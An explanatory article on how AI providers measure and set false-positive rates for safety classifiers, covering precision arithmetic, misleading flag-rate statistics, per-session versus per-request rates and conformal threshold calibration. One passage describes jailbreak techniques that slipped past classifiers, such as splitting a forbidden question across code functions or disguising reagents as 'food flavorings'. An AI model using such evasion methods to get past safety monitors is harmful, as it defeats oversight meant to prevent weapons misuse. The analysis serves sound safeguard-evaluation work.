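# Acceptable false-positive rates for AI safety classifiers, and how providers and deployers settle thresholds

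## What a safety classifier decides and what counts as a false positive

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores an AI model's inputs and outputs for prohibited content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or breaking into a computer network. Companies that sell access to large language models run classifiers alongside the model and block or divert text that scores too high. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests or answers. These errors are called false positives, and a classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests and answers that it flags.

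Several parties have a stake in that rate. The provider supplies the model and its built-in classifiers. Two providers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, have published most of the material discussed here. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a hospital or a software firm. The end user types the request, often without knowing whose model the product uses. Governments have a stake because the prohibited content concerns weapons and attacks on infrastructure. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, three days after its release. It had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.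 According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this led to more flags on benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

### One request, from score to consequence

Suppose a student using a tutoring app asks how laboratories grow influenza virus for vaccines. The deployer's app adds its own instructions and sends everything to the provider. A classifier gives the text a score, roughly an estimate of how likely it is to belong to a prohibited category. If the score is below a threshold the provider set in advance, the student gets an answer and never learns that a classifier ran. If the score is above the threshold, the system intervenes. The outcome depends on the threshold as well as the score, so a request that scores 0.6 passes at a threshold of 0.7 but fails at 0.5.

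What a classifier decides depends on which text it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic with two classifiers, one that read the request and one that read the answer as the model produced it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier predicted whether the full answer would be harmful, and it cut the answer off once the prediction crossed the threshold.

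Attackers found gaps in that arrangement. They scattered a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, or they had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that produced it. When they paid people to attack both systems, 13 serious attacks succeeded against the older one in 695,000 queries, and 2 succeeded against the exchange classifier in 226,000. The size of the improvement is uncertain because 2 is such a small count. But the researchers had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, so the exchange classifier's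 advantage did not come from refusing more of that ordinary traffic.

A classifier can also read the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. OpenAI does this for the two larger models in its GPT-5.6 family. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the system pauses the answer when the activations indicate that harmful content may be coming, and a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it resume.

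A flag can lead to different outcomes. The simplest is a refusal, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to expect as a normal response with a marker and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal can come before any output or partway through an answer, in which case the deployer should discard the partial answer. Another outcome is fallback, where a less capable model takes over the request. At launch, requests flagged on Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Anthropic argued that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal, which is probably true for the student but less so for someone who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 could not do the job.

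A flag may also lead only to closer review. Some systems send flagged content to a second, more accurate classifier before anyone sees an effect. OpenAI warns users of its programming interface and of Codex, its coding tool, that extra checks can delay an answer. After a series of risky-looking requests, those checks can temporarily apply to everything an account sends, including requests unrelated to biology or security. A notice about these checks does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. The account may also receive a warning, lose access temporarily or be banned. These measures can affect people who never sent a suspicious request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a deployer does not label its traffic by end user, its whole organisation may lose access because of one user's actions.

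A false-positive rate of 0.1% means little unless you know what a flag does. A wrongly flagged user might face a short delay or lose access to the model for a week.

Not every refusal comes from a classifier, because providers also train the main model to decline some requests. The model refuses in ordinary text, whereas a classifier's refusal carries the marker described above. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of 107 life-science tasks, counted the two separately. In most of the combinations of model and surrounding software it covered, blocks by the provider's filter outnumbered the model's own refusals. A deployer who counts them together will misjudge what changing the classifier's threshold can do, because it doesn't affect the model's own refusals.

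### Counting the errors

Each request is either harmful or benign, and the classifier either flags it or doesn't, which gives a table with four cells. As an invented but plausible example, suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 (true positives) | about 1,000 (false positives) | about 1,095 |
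| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | about 998,900 (true negatives) | about 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

A false negative is a harmful item that the classifier lets through. The usual rates are ratios of these cells:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 95 out of 100, or 95%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags: about 1,000 out of 999,900, or 0.1%.
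- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 95 out of about 1,095, or roughly 9%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, here about 0.11%.

So a classifier that makes a mistake on one benign request in a thousand is wrong about ten times out of eleven when it raises a flag. There is no contradiction in this. Benign requests outnumber harmful ones by nearly ten thousand to one, and a tiny fraction of an enormous group is still larger than nearly all of a small one. If p is the share of traffic that is harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

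precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

If harmful requests were ten times as common, at 1,000 in a million, the same classifier would have a precision of about 49%. At 10 in a million, its precision would fall below 1%. Better recall hardly helps at the original rate of 100 in a million, because catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 leaves precision at about 9%. Halving the false-positive rate raises precision to about 16%, and the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01% for half the flags to be right.

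The share of traffic that is harmful varies by category. OpenAI estimated from simulated use that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns (86 in a million) with GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, would break its harassment policy. That is close to the figure in the example, although it measures what the model would write rather than what users ask for, and harassment is much more common than weapons work.

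Low precision matters most when the consequence of a flag is severe. In the example, a provider that banned accounts on a single flag would ban about ten innocent requesters for each guilty one, assuming each request came from a different person. OpenAI says it sends accounts that reach set risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to human review, and it lists repeated attempts among the grounds for action. Repeated flags are better evidence than one flag only if errors are random, but they are not. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a chemist can collect a string of wrong flags that most users will never see.

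Recall also depends on whether one counts prompts, answers or both. On a set of deliberately difficult biology examples, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 monitors caught 87.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of the answers, but 94.8% overall, presumably because checking the answer catches some of what the prompt check missed. False positives add up in the same way, because a harmless exchange that goes through two checks has two chances of being flagged.

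### The rule behind the word "benign"

A written rule determines which requests count as "harmful" and which as "benign" in this arithmetic. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, a plain-language list of content that the classifier should block and content that it should allow. In the chemical-weapons example published by Sharma and colleagues, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is blocked. A language model then writes training examples from these categories. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines errors accordingly. A false positive is a classifier firing on "out-of-scope" content, and a false negative is in-scope content that it misses. Neither definition depends on whether anyone would have been harmed.

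This matters for dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. In August 2026 Anthropic was still deliberately sending Fable 5 users to a weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus may be harmless and still fall in a category that the provider means to block. Flagging it would then count as a true positive in Anthropic's table, though the researcher would consider it an error.

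A complaint about a classifier may be that it flagged something the rule allows, which is an error against the rule, or that it applied the rule correctly but the rule forbids too much, which is a disputed rule. Better training data or a different threshold can reduce errors against the rule, but they don't help the vaccine researcher, who needs the provider to change the rule or grant an exemption. If the provider computes its false-positive rate against its own rule, the rate will not include the researcher's complaint.

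Anthropic's billing terms may illustrate this difference. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, the company charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output. It limits the charge to categories where it measures low volumes of false positives, including "bio". The company also warns on the same page that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger this category. These statements can both be true if most of that work falls inside the dual-use rule, so that blocking it does not count as a false positive, or if few such requests arrive.

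Benchmarks also need a rule for what counts as a false positive. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 leading models 141 biology prompts, matched in framing and graded as benign, borderline or dual-use. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To judge which models refused the right prompts, they used Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Grok 4.20 came first with 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Youden's J is a better measure than the refusal rate alone, but models still score higher for refusing dual-use prompts, which is what the vaccine researcher objects to.

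Some false positives are clear mistakes in applying the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shipped with a filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that Base64 strings (data encoded as text) and git commit hashes (codes that label versions of a program) can trigger the filter because they resemble the ciphers that attackers use. A rule against weapons work doesn't cover commit hashes, so the provider would also consider flagging one an error.

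The launch of Fable 5 is a harder case. Anthropic released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a question about a lab result could end up with the weaker model. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, even though the classifier was working as Anthropic had set it up. The term makes sense because the content a provider wants to withhold can differ from the content its classifier is set to block. Anthropic did not want to withhold help with lab results, but it set the threshold well into harmless content to be surer of catching harmful content. It calls the harmless content that gets blocked a safety margin. Blocks within that margin are errors when judged by what Anthropic wants to withhold, even though Anthropic chose to accept them.

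Changing a classifier's rules can change what counts as a false positive. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now use it to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. For Fable 5, Anthropic had listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers block by design, so blocking a request that was correctly blocked before would now be an error. Some of the 60% reduction therefore comes from allowing more requests, which helps users but doesn't make the classifiers more accurate. A deployer whose staff never look for vulnerabilities would benefit only from the rest of the reduction.

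The rule may also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's trusted access programme gives vetted users looser safeguards, including some help with chaining several exploits together, which OpenAI blocks for users outside the programme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes refusing more dual-use requests from users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. Blocking the same request can therefore be correct for one account and a false positive for another, and nobody can tell which from a test set that contains only the text of requests.

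## What the published rates count

To publish a false-positive rate, a provider has to know which of its users' requests were benign. It usually doesn't know this for live traffic, because nobody has read and labelled millions of requests. Anthropic has published several figures that are similar to a false-positive rate, but each counts something different.

| Published figure | What it counts | Out of | Sample and period |
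|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 points (January 2025) | extra refusals with classifiers switched on | 5,000 conversations | random sample of Claude.ai traffic from Free and Pro users |
| 0.05% (January 2026) | requests the classifiers would have refused | requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | live traffic, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Under 5% (June 2026) | sessions in which a safeguard triggered | sessions with Claude Fable 5 | "early data", with no dates, sample size or definition of a session |

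A strict false-positive rate is the share of benign items that are wrongly flagged. None of these figures measures that. The 0.05% and under-5% figures include both correct and wrong flags, and the 0.38-point figure is the difference between two refusal rates.

### The 0.38-point rise

Sharma and colleagues first built a much stricter prototype of the system behind this figure. It refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because they had prioritized robustness in both the design and the thresholds. Even without labelled data, it is clear that nearly all of these refusals were false positives, since hardly any of those users can have been asking about weapons. An improved version that followed the same rules refused about 1.74% of traffic.

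The 0.38-point figure comes from a system built with the same improved method but with rules that covered only chemical weapons. The narrower rules probably explain much of the gap between 1.74% and 0.38 points, because a classifier that doesn't cover biological, radiological and nuclear topics has fewer chances to be wrong.

The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate with and without classifiers. The rate rose by 0.38 percentage points with the classifiers, or 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the rise was not statistically significant, which means the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause. The classifiers may still have caused some extra refusals. Treating the 19 as a simple count of rare events gives a 95% range of about 11 to 30 conversations, or roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

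This figure is still the closest in the table to a false-positive rate. If 100 conversations in every million were harmful, a sample of 5,000 would contain 0.5 harmful conversations on average, so nearly all of the 19 refusals must have been mistakes. The figure leaves out benign conversations that the model would have refused anyway, so it estimates only the refusals that the classifiers add. Users would see more refusals in total.

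### The 0.05% flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system in a shadow deployment, running it on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month and recording its decisions without acting on them. The 0.05% is a flag rate, meaning the share of all requests, harmful or benign, that the system would have refused.

The word "flag" is ambiguous here because the system works in two stages. A first check that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a more accurate classifier, and about one in 110 of those requests was refused. Anthropic could truthfully have given either 5.5% or 0.05% as the share of traffic its classifiers flagged. The lower number is the one that matters to users, because sending a request to the second classifier does not in itself refuse it.

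In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, the same 0.05% became a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused, with no restriction to harmless ones. The summary also calls it an 87% drop from the original system, which is the fall from 0.38 to 0.05. Those two numbers are not comparable, for several reasons:

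- The 0.38 is a rise above the model's own refusals, and the 0.05 is a total for the classifiers.
- The 0.38 is per conversation and the 0.05 is per request.
- The earlier rules covered chemical weapons only, and the later work also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- The samples came from different models, about a year apart.

These differences bias the comparison in different directions. Broader rules should produce more flags, which would make the later system look worse than it is, but counting by request should produce a lower rate than counting by conversation, which would make it look better.

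The 2026 paper offers a fairer comparison by testing its own version of the older two-classifier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is about a third. The difference in units alone could explain most of the gap between 0.073% and 0.38%. If a conversation contained five requests, each with an independent 0.073% chance of being flagged, about 0.36% of conversations would contain at least one flag. This is only an illustration, since the thresholds and rules also differed.

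The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% compares only the first and final systems. Two intermediate designs in the same comparison had even lower refusal rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system was the hardest of the four to break and used by far the least compute.

A refusal rate also depends on the traffic used to measure it. The older design and the exchange classifier refused the same share of WildChat traffic, but on Anthropic's own traffic the older design refused almost twice as many requests as the exchange classifier.

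### When a flag rate is a fair substitute

A flag rate can stand in for a false-positive rate under a condition that is easy to state. Let F be the flag rate, and keep p for the harmful share of traffic, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Correct and wrong flags together make up the total:

F = r × p + f × (1 − p), so f = (F − r × p) / (1 − p).

If p is tiny compared with F, the correct flags hardly matter and f is nearly equal to F. It isn't enough for p to be small in absolute terms. Take a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 requests in a million, and suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests:

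| Harmful requests per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 490 | 0.049% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 0.041% |
| 400 | 380 | 120 | 0.012% |

The flag rate is very close to the false-positive rate when 10 requests in a million are harmful, but overstates it about fourfold when 400 are. Readers can't tell from the flag rate alone which row applies. They can at least use it as a ceiling when harmful traffic is rare, because it is then never much lower than the false-positive rate.

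A flag rate becomes a worse substitute for the false-positive rate as classifiers get better. At the prototype's 44%, or even at 1.74%, correct flags are too small a share of the total to matter. At 0.05%, they could be a substantial share. A flag rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to the classifier's accuracy. If a group of people spends a week trying to break the model, the additional correct flags raise the flag rate but leave the false-positive rate unchanged.

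Fable 5's flag rate is under 5%. If it is near 5%, deliberate misuse is unlikely to account for much of it, so the rate is close to a direct measure of how often safeguards interrupt legitimate work. It is a poor guide to how often the classifier flags requests wrongly under Anthropic's rule, because that rule also counts flags on dual-use requests as correct, and the share of traffic it covers may not be small.

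### What "less than 5% of sessions" leaves open

Anthropic described the Fable 5 figure in two ways in its launch announcement: the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions", and early data shows that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. These are equivalent in Anthropic's apps, where a triggered safeguard causes a fallback to Opus 4.8. For developers they differ because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the programming interface blocks a flagged request by default and falls back only if the developer has arranged it. A count of fallbacks would therefore miss blocked requests that a count of triggers would include.

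Anthropic published the figure on 9 June 2026, the day of the launch, so the early data presumably came from before the general release. Customers with early access may have used the model quite differently from the public. After the Amazon report, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that flags more benign coding requests, and the figure predates that classifier.

"Less than 5%" is also only an upper limit, so the actual rate could be 4.9% or 1%. The announcement does not define "session", which could mean a ten-minute chat or an agent (a model working through a task by itself) working on a codebase all night.

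### From requests to sessions

The choice between requests and sessions can change a rate by a factor of a hundred. Suppose the classifier flags each request with probability q, independently of all the others. A session of n requests escapes without a flag with probability (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one flag is

S = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At q = 0.05%, the results are:

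| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

The near match in the third row depends on the session length chosen for the example, so it does not show that Sonnet 4.5's and Fable 5's safeguards are equally strict. With sessions of 100 requests, Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.05% per request becomes 4.9% per session, just inside the limit Anthropic gave for Fable 5. With sessions of 10 requests, a session rate of 5% would imply 0.51% per request, about ten times Sonnet 4.5's rate. Anthropic also says it made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, which points to a higher rate per request.

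It is also wrong to assume that flags are independent. An exchange classifier evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation, so content that raised its score at the tenth request is still part of its input at the eleventh. People also stay on a subject, so a toxicologist's session may contain fifty questions about toxins while a novelist's contains none. Users react to flags too, by rephrasing the request or giving up.

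When flags cluster within sessions, a smaller share of sessions contains a flag. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of a million requests, spread evenly over 10,000 sessions of 100 requests each. If the flags fall independently, they appear in about 490 sessions, or 4.9%. If they come in groups of ten, each in a separate session, they appear in 50 sessions, or 0.5%. If the classifier flags every request in the sessions it flags at all, they appear in only 5 sessions, or 0.05%. When every session has n requests and a fraction q of all requests is flagged, the share of sessions with a flag is between q and n × q.

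For the same reasons, one cannot calculate Fable 5's rate per request from its published session rate. Even if Anthropic announced that Fable 5 sessions averaged exactly 100 requests, and each had close to that number, a session rate of 5% could mean anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of requests.

The more useful unit depends on the product. When someone asks a chatbot unrelated questions, a false positive blocks only one answer, so the rate per request is a reasonable measure. An agent may send hundreds of requests per job, and a single block can stop the job if the developer has no fallback. For an agent's deployer, a rate of 0.05% per request could mean anything from a rare nuisance to a failure in one job out of twenty.

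### Who receives the flags

Rates can be low on average but much higher for particular groups. Sharma and colleagues tested 1,000 WildChat conversations that a language model had judged to be about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they had added on Claude.ai traffic in general.

They also ran the classifiers on exam questions. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. Every exam question is benign, so these are false-positive rates in the strict sense. Unlike the traffic figures, however, they don't represent ordinary use, since hardly anyone asks Claude GPQA questions. The researchers attributed the high GPQA rate to the difficulty of the material, which may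 exceed what the classifier understands.

Such a rate can be hidden in an overall average, which weights each group's rate by its share of traffic. Suppose advanced chemistry made up 1% of conversations and the classifiers flagged 26% of them. Those flags would contribute 0.26 percentage points to the announced overall rate of 0.38%. The other 99% of conversations would have a rate of about 0.12%, or one in 800. The chemists would see more than 200 times as many flags per conversation as everyone else.

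The same thing can happen with a language or a type of task. If the classifier flagged requests in one language ten times as often as requests in other languages, and that language made up 0.5% of traffic, an overall rate of 0.050% would rise only to about 0.052%. Rounded to two decimal places, the published figure would still be 0.05%.

Two classifiers with the same overall false-positive rate can also make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared a classifier that reads the model's internal activations with classifiers that read the text, with each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The activation classifier flagged more benign scientific requests. A provider that switched to it from a text classifier could report the same rate while making the product worse for scientists.

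The block on biology queries at Fable 5's launch was an extreme case. If biology had accounted for 3% of sessions and every one of them had fallen back, the overall fallback rate could still have been under 5%. The announcement said that Fable 5 performs as well as the less restricted Mythos 5 in the other 95% of sessions. That would have been true, but of no use to a biologist because it would have excluded every biology session.

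Anthropic did once publish an estimate of how concentrated a safeguard's effects would be. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original system card on a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of it. Companies that build AI models probably send more than average, which would lower the share. Still, the 0.1% figure is far more useful to a deployer than the 0.03% figure alone, because most deployers can work out whether they are in the affected group. Anthropic soon replaced this safeguard, which had covertly weakened the model's help, with a visible fallback, so the estimate doesn't describe current behaviour.

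Outside tests can give a different rate without contradicting the under-5% figure, because that figure is about sessions with a different mix of work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its benchmark collection.

### Relative reductions and labelled samples

Since the launch, Anthropic has mostly described changes in relative terms. On 7 August 2026, it announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Without a starting rate for biology, nobody can calculate the new overall rate from that figure. Suppose 5% of sessions originally triggered a fallback, each with a single cause. The overall rate would fall to about 2.9% if biology caused half of those fallbacks, but only to about 4.6% if it caused a tenth.

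When Fable 5.1 was released in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same percentage again, with 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. This is probably the August improvement, because Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that the new model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A reader who treated the two announcements as separate cuts would calculate a combined reduction of about 98%.

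The Fable 5.1 card also reports a measure much closer to a strict false-positive rate. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive, such as fixing a known flaw or responding to a break-in. It then measured how many of those sessions each newer model's safeguards would block. The denominator includes only sessions the grader judged benign, so correct flags cannot inflate the result. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

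The grader can mislabel sessions, and when it mistakes a blocked harmful session for defensive work, the correct block is counted as a false positive. The sample also excludes traffic unrelated to security, so the result applies to people who defend computer systems, not to novelists or accountants. But for a security firm choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the result is more informative than any average over all users.

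The card separately reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5.1, the configuration it evaluates with these safeguards off, so the low refusal rate is evidence about the model's own caution, not about the classifiers. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 can still block the same requests.

Comparisons between companies need the same care with numerators and denominators. OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 monitors measure recall. They cannot be compared with Anthropic's flag rates, because a monitor could reach the same recall with few false positives or many. RefusalBench gives every model the same biology prompts, so its refusal rates can be compared across models. But it uses prompts chosen to probe the boundary, and a provider's ordinary users may send very few requests of that kind.

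## Choosing a threshold to meet a target rate

The usual way to set a threshold starts from a target false-positive rate, which a provider picks by weighing the cost of blocked work against the cost of missed harm. Suppose the target is 0.1% and the provider has 10,000 requests that it knows to be benign. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on all 10,000 requests and record the scores.
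2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold equal to the 11th-highest score. Barring ties, ten requests score above it, which is 0.1% of the sample.
4. Count the flags on a second set of benign requests that played no part in choosing the threshold.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as a formula. If *a* is the target rate, the threshold is the (1 − *a*) quantile of the benign scores, meaning the score that only a fraction *a* of them exceeds. A provider that uses a different benign sample can therefore get a different threshold, even if it leaves the classifier alone.

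Even the simple last step can go wrong. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that a public project's code estimated each false-positive rate by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points on a curve, instead of counting flags at the threshold. For one classifier, the code reported a rate of 50%, but a direct count gave 23 flags in 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%. The reported rate was wrong for 19 of the project's 21 classifiers.

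It is also hard to find 10,000 requests that are known to be benign. A provider can filter harmful requests out of real traffic, but the filter also removes some harmless requests that look harmful, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to flag. A threshold set on the filtered sample will then flag more than the target share of all benign traffic. A threshold set on unfiltered traffic will flag less than the target share, because harmful requests take up places at the top of the ranking and push the threshold up. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, they take up at most a tenth of the places at a target of 0.1%, but they could fill every place at a target of 0.01%.

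### Starting from harmful examples

A provider can instead score a set of known attacks and lower the threshold until the classifier catches a target share of them. The provider then has to accept whatever false-positive rate results.

Cunningham and colleagues used both methods in one system. They set the second classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. For the first classifier, which uses less compute, they chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal test sets, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. Recall matters more at the first stage because an attack missed there never reaches the second classifier, whereas a false alarm only uses some extra compute.

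With a single threshold, a provider that fixes one rate gives up control of the other. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the trade-off for several classifiers, setting their thresholds on 10,000 WildChat prompts. The test set included 344 harmful requests that Google's Gemma 4 model would answer in at least one wording. The table gives the number of these that three publicly available classifiers missed:

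| Target false-positive rate | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 298 | 344 | 338 |
| 1% | 177 | 245 | 321 |
| 10% | 39 | 85 | 272 |

These are difficult requests, and the same classifiers catch a much larger share of more obvious ones. Even so, the table shows that Qwen3Guard caught none of the 344 at a strict false-positive target of 0.1%. To catch 85% of them with WildGuard, a provider would have to accept a false-positive rate between 5% and 10%.

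Starting from benign requests is practical because they are plentiful. Examples of people seeking help with weapons are rare, and most of those a provider has come from its own testers. High recall on these examples is weak evidence that a classifier will catch an attack nobody has tried yet.

### How many benign examples a target needs

A small sample cannot confirm a small rate. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that n independent benign requests produce no flags at all is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for f:

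(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, which gives f ≈ 3/n. So if a classifier flags none of n benign requests, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign requests with no flags, and confirming a rate below 0.05% takes about 6,000.

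A few flags in the sample raise the requirement:

| Flags in the sample | Requests needed to confirm 0.1% | Requests needed to confirm 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 | about 9,500 |
| 3 | about 7,800 | about 15,500 |
| 5 | about 10,500 | about 21,000 |

For the provider with 10,000 requests, exactly 0.1% of the sample scores above the threshold, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The provider may therefore be flagging almost twice as many benign requests as it intended.

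Some general statistical bounds are too loose to help at such low rates. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove that when a threshold is set on m independent safe examples, its false-positive rate will, with 95% confidence, exceed the target by no more than √(1.84/m). With 10,000 examples, that margin is about 1.4 percentage points. This is tolerable for a target of 5%, but for a target of 0.1% it guarantees only a rate below about 1.5%. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million examples. The rule of three needs far fewer because it takes into account how rare flags were in the sample.

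All of these counts apply only if the examples are independent. Fifty questions from one toxicologist tend to get similar scores, so they give the provider less information than fifty questions from fifty people. A sample of 3,000 requests from 100 users may be little more informative than 100 independent examples.

### The conformal threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that get guarantees from the ranking of scores, without assuming anything about their distribution. Applying it to a classifier changes the usual procedure only slightly.

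Take n benign calibration scores, sorted from lowest to highest, and a target rate a. The conformal threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The classifier flags a new request if its score is above that one.

To see why this works, imagine adding the score of one new benign request to the n old ones. If the new request comes from the same kind of traffic, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands above position k, and there are n + 1 − k such positions. The chance of a false positive is therefore

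(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1),

which is at most a, because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a). Tied scores can only lower the chance further.

The formula also sets a minimum sample size. Because k cannot be larger than n, n must be at least 1/a − 1, which is 999 examples for a target of 0.1% and 1,999 for 0.05%. With a 0.1% target and exactly 999 examples, k is ⌈1,000 × 0.999⌉ = 999, so the threshold is the highest benign score in the sample. With 998 examples, k is still 999, but there is no 999th score, so the only way to keep the guarantee would be to flag nothing.

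The conformal method needs only 999 examples here, while the rule of three requires 3,000, because the two methods give different guarantees. The conformal guarantee is that the false-positive rate will be 0.1% or less on average over all the calibration samples the provider might have drawn. The threshold from any particular sample may do worse. With 999 examples, there is a 37% chance that the provider's actual threshold flags more than 0.1% of benign traffic, and a 5% chance that it flags more than 0.3%. Reducing the chance of exceeding 0.1% to 5% takes about 3,000 examples, with the threshold at the highest score. A provider that will use one threshold for months should care more about that particular threshold than about the average.

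The conformal correction is tiny for larger samples. With 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1%, it moves the threshold from the 11th-highest score to the 10th-highest.

The guarantee covers benign traffic as a whole, so a classifier can meet its target while flagging a quarter of advanced chemistry questions. It doesn't cover recall. It also assumes that the provider fixed the classifier before collecting the calibration scores, and that new benign traffic is exchangeable with the old, meaning that shuffling the old and new requests together would make no statistical difference.

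### A test on email filters

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones for filtering emails. As with chatbot requests, the aim was to catch the bad items without flagging more than a set share of the good ones, in this case 1%. They assembled 39,935 public emails, set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for conformal calibration, and tuned the ordinary threshold on a separate validation set. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. They trained BERT, a small language model, to score the emails, and also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability of phishing.

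| Model | False-positive rate, ordinary | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

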